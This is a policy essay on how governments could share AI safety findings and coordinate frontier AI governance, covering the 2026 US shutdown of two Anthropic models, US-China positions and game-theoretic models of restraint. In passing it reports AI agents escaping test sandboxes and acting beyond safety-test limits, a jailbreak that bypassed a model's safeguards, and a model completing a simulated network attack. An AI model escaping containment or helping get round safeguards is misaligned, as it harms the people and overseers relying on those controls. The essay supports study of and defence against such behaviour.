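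Governments sign information-protection agreements to exchange secrets. The United States and Britain have had one since 1961, and the United States and the EU since 2007. A typical agreement does not oblige either side to share anything, but the receiver of a document must give it protection similar to the sender's, use it only for the agreed purpose and get the sender's consent before showing it to a third country.

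The sender's right to forbid onward sharing is called originator control. It encourages governments to share, but it can delay a warning. If the United States tells Britain about a weakness in a model and Britain later sees criminals exploiting it in Kenya, British officials have to ask the United States before they give Kenya the details. Intelligence agencies reduce this problem by adding a short version of the report, without the sensitive parts, that the receiver may pass on. Institutes could write such a version of every serious finding before anyone needs it.

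Computer emergency teams use a simpler system of colour labels called the Traffic Light Protocol. Red information is for the named recipients only, amber is for their organisations and clients, green is for the wider security community, and clear is for everyone. The labels have no legal force, but a team can start using them immediately, without a treaty or security clearances.

A government may also need a company's consent to share its trade secrets. Information generally counts as a trade secret if it has commercial value because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer could therefore weaken its claim to trade secret protection by giving an institute the design of its safeguards without a confidentiality agreement. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, and the EU's AI Act requires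 the Commission to protect those it obtains.

Chatham House urges companies to share whatever has no implications for security or competition, such as methods of explaining a model's behaviour and interpretations of data protection law. This leaves out most of what a government needs to judge a dangerous model, though it would be easy to agree to. Federico Fusco makes a more useful proposal, described in Biometric Update, that evaluators keep confidential the findings that could help someone carry out an attack. A company could not use this rule to withhold a result that was merely embarrassing.

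### How the chemical weapons organisation protects secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has handled industrial secrets since 1997, and its 193 members include the United States, China and Russia. Members declare their relevant chemical plants, and inspectors visit some of them. An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention sets the rules on confidentiality:

- The state that supplies information chooses how sensitive it is. The organisation's three levels are Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected.
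- Staff may see only what their work requires, and they must keep it secret for five years after they leave.
- Every member receives enough information to be confident that the others are complying, but may use it only for purposes of the convention.
- If someone leaks information, the director-general investigates and can lift a staff member's immunity so that a national court can try the case. A special commission handles disputes in which a state and the organisation are both involved.

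Inspectors can also limit what they learn. When they analyse a sample at a plant, they can set their equipment to report only chemicals on an agreed list, which keeps the rest of the company's recipe secret. The pass-or-fail tests proposed for AI laboratories follow the same principle, but nobody has a complete list of the dangerous things a model might do.

The rules have not prevented every spying attempt or leak. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had parked a car full of hacking equipment next to the OPCW's headquarters, although Russia was a member of the organisation. A year later, internal documents about a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public, and investigators concluded that two former officials had broken the confidentiality rules.

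An AI agency would have to expect spying by its members and leaks by its staff. A leaked chemical declaration might lose a company some business, but a leaked jailbreak could be used worldwide within hours. The agency would therefore be wise to store results and severity scores, and leave weights and working jailbreaks with the developer.

### What the institutes have tested together

The institutes' joint tests have mostly been about testing methods. In a first trial in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in how they set up a test could change the result.

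Singapore led a larger exercise in 2025 on two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The institutes tested them with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Human reviewers and another AI model both judged the answers.

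The safeguards' effectiveness varied with the language and the type of harm. The human and automated judges also disagreed, more often in some languages than in others. The institutes concluded that they needed translations that fitted local circumstances and clearer instructions for reviewers. A country that tested only in English, with an automated judge, could therefore pass a model that was less safe in the country's own language.

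The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyber-attacks. The institutes used both open and closed models, with tasks from public benchmarks. They published what they had learned about running such tests and said much less about what the models could do. The papers on the two 2025 exercises do not list the United States as a participant.

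These exercises show that institutes can make their tests more alike without exchanging secrets. They provide little evidence about whether governments would share a worrying result on an unreleased model, because the models and benchmarks were already available.

The British and American institutes have exchanged more sensitive findings with developers. In 2025 the American institute found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI later published an outline of this work but left out the prompts and attack methods that would have let others repeat it.

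### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could end foreign access to a model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the US Treasury secretary about this, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

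On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, because American export law can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's country. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

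Anthropic could see which account sent a request but could not reliably check the user's nationality. A payment card or network address may show where someone is, but not their citizenship, and an American company's account may serve staff from twenty countries. The order took effect at once, and the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald. If a filter had blocked 99.9% of a million foreign users, 1,000 would still have got through. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone.

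The controls lasted 18 days, but the models did not all become available again at the same time. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence for Mythos 5, so some American organisations regained access after two weeks. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees. This made the rule workable, since Anthropic could check a list of organisations much more easily than the nationalities of millions of users. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

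The evidence for the order is in dispute. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders could not check its account because the government did not publish the evidence they needed.

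The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown explains that the Commerce Department had never before controlled an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code. The department had also advised that using software remotely, like renting computing capacity, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, so the dispute gave other countries no settled rule to rely on.

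### What allies learned about depending on access

Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order did not exempt it. British officials asked for an exemption and were reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos and lost it days after Anthropic made the offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

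Both had dealt with a willing company, but its government could overrule it in an afternoon. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that within a week, more than 100 American and allied cyber experts called for an end to the restrictions. The French AI and Digital Council's note on the episode, *Fable 5, Mythos 5: Europe's Wake-Up Call* (2026), argued for more European control over digital technology.

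In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, although it gave comparable American organisations access, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Next Web in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that the White House dropped this request in October after British lobbying.

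The institute was soon testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). But the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution is justified, because the US framework for frontier models was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

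A legal right to test a model would help only up to a point. The EU can demand access under its AI Act, but if the US government forbade that access, the developer would have to break one of the two laws or leave one market. Rasser proposes an American review agency set up by law, with a path towards mutual recognition, in which allies accept each other's evaluations. An ally could then rely on American results when it could not test the model itself. To trust tests it had not seen, it would need at least the methods and part of the logs.

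### What to tell an ally and a rival

An institute might find that an unreleased model can take over a company's network without human help. The British institute announced a result close to this in April. A preview of Mythos had become the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

An ally would need all three numbers. With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute might divide up the rest of its findings like this:

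| Finding | To an ally | To a rival | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can complete this kind of attack | At once | Before the model's release | Both have hospitals and power stations to protect |
| The name of the model and the success rate | At once | When the developer announces the model | An early notice exposes a commercial secret and a target for theft |
| Defences that stopped the attack | At once | At once, in general terms | Mostly helps defenders |
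| Unrepaired software flaws that the model used | Only to those who can repair them | After the repair, or sooner if criminals are already using them | Either government's hackers could use them |
| The steps at which the model usually failed | To the ally's institute | No | Shows a rival what to train its own model to do |
| Full logs and jailbreaks | To named testers, under an agreement | No | Others could repeat the attack |
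| Access to the model | If the developer and its government agree | No | The receiver could use it to attack |

The rival would receive only a short message saying that a model can now carry out such attacks, that it may be available within weeks, and which defences work. That is much less than an ally would get, but it is enough for a government to tell its hospitals to install overdue security updates and disconnect their most important systems from the internet.

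Even this message could be difficult to send. If the developer is American, its agreement with the British institute may forbid sharing it. The institute could also lose access to the next model if it told Beijing against Washington's wishes. An American institute would have a different problem. Chatham House notes that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos against adversaries, so if Washington told Chinese officials that a new model could take over networks, they might reasonably hear a threat. American agencies might also object to advice that would help China fix vulnerabilities those agencies were exploiting.

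Washington has suggested talks with Beijing on testing methods, which would avoid most of these conflicts because a method reveals little about any particular model. For findings, the two governments could agree on the wording of the short message in advance, so that they would not have to argue about secrets each time they sent one.

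## Is an international regime better than national rules alone?

Governments can exchange warnings and test methods while each keeps its own laws. Under an international regime, each would also have to accept shared rules on what its own companies may do. The US government rejects the idea. The Chinese government supports it in principle but has shown no sign of wanting to slow its own developers.

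### Where national rules fall short

A country can supervise its own developers well and still be harmed by careless developers elsewhere. One of OpenAI's agents reached an Australian health portal, but Australia had no say in how the company secured its tests. The problem also extends to companies outside the United States. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models that have acted outside the limits of a safety test.

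Suppose a better sandbox would cost $10 million and prevent an expected $30 million of damage, of which only $6 million would fall in the developer's own country. A government that counts only its own losses has no reason to require the sandbox. If all the affected governments decided together, they would require it, because it would prevent damage worth three times its cost. This difference between national and joint decisions would exist even if every government were competent and honest.

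A strict country may also lose business to a lax one, though the evidence for this is mixed. The big developers still sell in the EU despite its AI Act, so a large market can apparently be strict without losing them. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes an opposite effect, a "race to the top". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks recruits who chose the company for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He still wants legislation, which suggests he doesn't think this effect is enough.

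Fear of rivals is harder to dismiss. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among American developers that progress may soon have to slow, but that no lab can slow down alone without falling behind. Countries face the same problem if they slow development on their own.

National rules also conflict with each other. Rasser points out that in June one government's order took two of Anthropic's models offline for users everywhere. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) describes the US and Chinese governments as moving towards deciding who may use their countries' best models, partly because each fears the other will use them to attack. He expects bans on the rival's models to be costly. Airbnb reportedly uses a Chinese model for customer service, and Chinese open models account for more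 than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models.

### The calls to pace the frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to back international work on tools, both technical and institutional, for controlling the speed of automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counted 1,224 names, while Willison counted 1,324, presumably because people kept signing. Signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

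The letter is more modest than its title suggests. Its signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that the world "lacks" these tools, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their reasoning as a claim that no company or country can slow things down alone.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the other was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

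His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each developer would admit resident evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make models safer. He also thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

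In November he outlined a possible US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, resident evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips, a combination the Chinese government has strongly criticised.

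### When is a promise enough?

Game theory helps show what a regime would need. In a simple game, two states each choose whether to restrain their developers by following agreed safety rules or to ignore the rules and race. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to state A and the second is its value to state B. The numbers are invented.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
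| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A does better by racing. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint.

Promises don't help here, because trust would make cheating more tempting. If A became certain that B would show restraint, racing would gain A 2 points instead of 1. A penalty of more than 2 points for racing would make restraint the better choice in every case, though it would have to be larger if some cheating went undetected.

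With the other numbers unchanged, a state that races alone could get 2 instead of 5. This could happen because an unsafe lead would be worth less if agents from a hurried project escaped at home as well as abroad.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state now prefers restraint if the other restrains, but still prefers to race if the other races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If A thinks B will restrain with probability q, restraint is worth 3q to A on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. A therefore does better by restraining when q is above one half.

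If A puts the chance that the other side will show restraint at 40%, restraint is worth 1.2 to A and racing 1.4, so A races even though it would rather not. At 60%, the values are 1.8 and 1.6, so A restrains itself. Inspections or regular notices are enough, without any threat of sanctions, if they raise A's confidence from 40% to 60%.

The more a state fears restraining alone, the more confident it must be that its rival will restrain too. If the payoff for restraining alone were −3 instead of 0, A would restrain only if it were more than 80% sure that B would do the same. A government that believes coming second means being dominated by its rival will therefore demand much better verification than one that expects only to lose some sales.

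Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can also make restraint possible. If each state responds to cheating by racing forever, a cheater gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round, while mutual restraint gives each state 3 every round. With these payoffs, neither state gains by cheating if the chance of another round is always at least one half. But a state that expects one fast push to give it a permanent lead does not expect later rounds to matter. This is one reason self-improving AI worries people who otherwise trust gradual diplomacy.

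### The American position

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set out the American position in a speech to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 (Lexington Institute, *Kratsios On AI*). He rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, he was also sceptical of voluntary compacts, and only the United States pushed back, while other countries mostly called for cooperation.

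Kratsios gave fuller reasons in New Delhi the following February. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people and "so it must be local". He said that global bodies would bring bureaucracy, and that a focus on speculative risks would shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He also announced an initiative to help industry write standards for AI agents. He therefore objects more to international control than to standards as such.

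President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's September essay appeared. He told journalists in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The next day he described the calls for government action as part of a "SICK conspiracy" (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

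Reports differ on what Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) says he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* says he opposed "robust regulation". The first wording covers only international rules, but the second would also cover strong American ones. In both reports, he called AI "almost completely good" and said its bad elements needed careful management.

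The United States has been less hostile to oversight in practice than in these speeches. By November the Trump administration had set up reviews of models before release, used export controls on Anthropic and agreed to an incident channel with China. It has repeatedly been willing to restrain AI companies, as long as the US government makes the decision.

### The Chinese position and everyone else's

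A journalist asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, about the American calls to slow down. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he said no country or company could develop effective solutions alone, the UN should be the main channel, and governments should promptly strengthen safeguards against losing control of AI. In the published answer, he neither offered to slow down nor explicitly refused.

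Other reactions were less diplomatic. The day before, Guo had said that "fearmongering" and confrontation would only disrupt global governance, and the state-run Global Times had called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. The podcast presents these reactions as a refusal to slow down, which is a fair reading because Amodei wanted China to stay behind while everyone slowed.

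China prefers bodies with wide membership. People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) reports that Guo invited more states to join the World AI Cooperation Organization in October. China gives up little by supporting such bodies while they impose no limits on its developers. China's position would be easier to judge if one of these bodies proposed a binding test.

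Many other governments want more than either power has offered. NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"* reports that Mark Carney called for a global framework in Shenzhen on 18 November. At a minimum, he wanted governments to develop ways of monitoring AI and to share lessons from incidents. He had met Xi the day before. According to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), the Canadian account of that meeting includes a promise of more cooperation but no mechanism or timetable.

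### Which game are they playing?

Public statements are weak evidence of whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. A state in a prisoner's dilemma benefits from persuading its rival that it would restrain itself, and a state in an assurance game may talk about winning only because it distrusts its rival. What governments fear and what they have already given up are better evidence.

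Chinese and American fears about frontier AI increasingly overlap. In September a Chinese standards committee published a framework that covers models improving themselves, deceiving evaluators and breaking out of test environments, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Amodei lists similar dangers. But the framework is only guidance, and it doesn't give outside evaluators the right to stay inside a laboratory during training.

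So far neither government has given up much. Both have considered or imposed limits on who may use their best models, but such limits also keep useful tools from a rival, so they are consistent with either game. Neither has offered to slow training if the other does. In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks with China as an American official, says both countries see AI as one of their most important areas of competition. OpenAI's pause in September provides little evidence about whether rivals would slow down together, because its own agents had repeatedly escaped, which gave it reason to stop whatever others did.

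The United States and China probably face different incentives on containing AI agents than on limiting training speed. A stronger sandbox protects the country that builds it, and skipping one saves a developer little time, so agreed containment rules may need only assurance that the other side is complying. These rules could therefore start soon, with regular reports and some inspections. A limit on training speed is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because a state that broke it might gain a military lead. Such a limit would need penalties that are effective against either country, and nobody has yet found any.

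### Would the leader lose, and would the rival cheat?

Trump's main objection is that the United States would give up its advantage. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and light regulation as a way to stay ahead. But an equal slowdown would not by itself shrink the lead. If American developers are nine months ahead and both countries spend six more months on safety work, the Americans are still nine months ahead.

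A deal that kept the United States permanently ahead would reassure Washington, but Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China wouldn't sign it. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal. The threat could backfire, because China can restrict the rare earths used in missiles and drones, and American data centres depend on Chinese components.

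Some critics doubt that the lead matters as much as Amodei thinks. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and why it would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. These are good questions that Amodei's essay needs to answer. But Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, so his argument counts against seeking the largest possible lead more than it supports slowing down unilaterally.

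Amodei raises the objection that a rival might cheat, and wants any deal with authoritarian states to take the difficulty of verification seriously. Trust is already low. In September US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models, and China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. The best reply is to start with rules where cheating would matter less. A state that secretly kept a weak sandbox would gain little and endanger its own networks. Hiding a huge training run might gain it a great deal, so limits on training should wait until inspectors can check them.

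### Would shared rules be bad rules?

If governments agree on standards too early, they may lock in poor methods. Fist and colleagues support preparing for a slowdown but worry that governments would regulate in counterproductive ways. Amodei's view of the 2023 pause proposal also supports this objection, since an agreement signed then would have rested on experience with much weaker models. National rules go out of date too, but countries that try different rules can compare the results, and each government can correct its mistakes without needing the others to agree.

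The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows how a treaty can stay flexible. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on substances it already covers, as long as that majority includes most of the rich countries and most of the developing countries voting. The change then binds all members without new ratification. In 1987 the members agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting gases, and by 1990 they had agreed to end it. But states would be slower to join an AI agreement with this procedure, because they would be accepting future limits they could not veto.

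Kratsios also argues that a focus on safety entrenches incumbents. China Daily, a state newspaper, similarly called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium podcast. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic leads the market it wants governments to regulate. One answer is to apply costly duties only to the most capable models, which a new company is unlikely to build first. This doesn't work for pacing, which would hold back challengers as well. Leaving everything to national governments doesn't avoid the problem either, because a large company can lobby a minister who decides model by model more easily than a start-up can.

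### Who would hold the power?

Kratsios warns that governments could use safety as an excuse for "tyrannical control". A body that could stop any training run in the world would attract people who wanted to misuse it, and citizens of member states could not vote its leaders out. This is a serious objection to a joint laboratory or a world licensing office, but a much weaker one to a body that only audits national regulators, because it would not hold models or chips.

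National rules alone also concentrate power. In the June shutdown, one American cabinet member decided whether people in nearly 200 countries could use a model. An agreement that required reasons for such a decision and a review of it would have limited that power, but the United States has little incentive to accept such limits.

China objects to small groups of countries deciding for the rest. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, urged governments not to form exclusive groups or impose ideological barriers in AI, according to UA.News' *China urges against blocs in AI development*. Many smaller countries share the concern because they would have to follow rules they did not write. Without a regime, however, a few companies and two governments make most of the decisions. A founding group could reduce the problem by publishing its entry conditions and giving later members equal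 votes, though those members would still have had no say in the first rules.

### Is diplomacy too slow?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Some politicians agree that governments are too slow. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter whose signatories called on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework themselves, with outside verification, because AI was likely to move faster than governments.

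Past treaties give a rough test of this claim. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double every five months. The last column shows how many times they would double at that rate between the start of each effort and the treaty's entry into force.

| Treaty | Start | Signed or adopted | In force | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | April 1986 (Chernobyl) | September 1986 | October 1986 | 1 |
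| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 5 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 (first US draft) | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11 |
| Partial ban on nuclear tests | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 12 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 41 |

Five doublings would multiply a capability 32 times, and extrapolating the trend to 41 doublings would be unjustified. Even the Montreal Protocol's 25 months would be a long time in AI. Anthropic went from a preview of Mythos in April 2026 to Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. A treaty that fixed its tests at the start of negotiations would be obsolete by the time it took effect.

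National law can be just as slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. That took longer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only orders from a government acting alone are reliably fast, and the June shutdown showed how badly a hurried order can fit the problem.

The objection therefore counts more against detailed treaties than against international agreements in general. The accident convention was agreed quickly because it covered only notification and everyone had just seen why that mattered. Amodei's own answer, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, is that companies should set voluntary standards while governments work on laws. That would save time, but no penalties would deter a company when it most wanted to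 ignore the standards.

### Recognising each other's rules

Mutual recognition of test results would let countries keep their own laws without making developers repeat tests. If ten countries each required a three-week test, a developer taking them one after another would spend 30 weeks on testing, compared with three under mutual recognition. This arrangement would partly meet Kratsios's demand for local governance, since each government would still decide what to do about a bad result.

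Recognition depends on trust in the other country's inspectors, which takes time to build. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to work towards accepting each other's inspections of medicine factories, but never fully carried out that part of the deal. They signed a new version in 2017, and the American regulator did not finish recognising its counterparts in all EU member states until July 2019. AI tests are less mature than factory inspections, so even allies should expect some delay.

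A developer could also choose the most lenient tester in the group, and every member would then rely on that country's standards. Members would need to audit each other and be free to stop accepting results from a weak institute. The United States and China do not yet have much testing to recognise in each other's systems. Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that their binding rules mainly cover services offered to the public in mainland China. An American certificate for an unreleased model might have no Chinese equivalent.

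### Starting with a small club

Amodei's second step is a group of democracies that would agree on standards before approaching China. Such a group can move faster than the UN because its members trust each other more. The United States has shown that it will join one. In November, it and nine partners agreed to the San Francisco Declaration to protect AI supply chains.

A club of countries can start small and grow. Twenty-three countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, now has 166 members. Countries joined because membership gave them better access to markets. An AI club would need a comparable benefit, such as easier sales for models that members had tested, or early warnings. Members could also offer access to advanced chips, but China would probably see that as the containment it already complains about.

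What the club agrees on matters more than its size. If its members slow AI development and China doesn't, they lose a month of their lead for each month of delay, so they can't slow down for long. But they benefit from secure sandboxes and shared test methods even if nobody outside the club adopts them. A club should therefore begin with these and leave limits on the pace of development for an agreement that includes China. China could also adopt the club's test methods more easily later if the club had not designed them to exclude it.

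### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. Garekar also thinks global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident. If they are right, diplomats should prepare a text before that happens.

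The Washington–Moscow hotline and the nuclear notification convention give this view some support, since both followed a crisis within a year. But crises do not always lead to quick agreement. WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 began to spread, and by then the United States had announced its withdrawal from the organisation. The AI incidents of summer 2026 have so far led to a planned channel and some voluntary declarations.

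A crisis could also make cooperation harder. The Trivium podcast suggests that after a major incident China might tighten its control over models with downloadable weights but, judging by its handling of COVID-19, withhold information about what had happened. If an American AI agent had caused the damage, anger in China could rule out a deal for months. Fist and colleagues worry that a frightened public would demand hasty measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. If the first large incident were severe enough, an agreement afterwards would come too late.

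Preparing a text still takes little effort compared with these risks. At the current rate of doubling, cyber capabilities would grow to eight times their starting level during 15 months of negotiations after a crisis, but to about 1.5 times that level if a draft cut the negotiations to three months. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways of verifying them. The German Marshall Fund also wants the two governments to build channels now, although it had low expectations of September's summit.

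Drafters could settle an agreement's definitions, notification forms and inspection procedures in advance, and leave the limits blank until they knew what had gone wrong. They could rehearse the procedures with real laboratories, since an untested inspection plan might fail when governments first needed it. The United States has ruled out global governance, but it has agreed to talk to China about incidents and has suggested comparing test methods. The two governments could begin a draft in those talks without either president having to accept a limit on AI.
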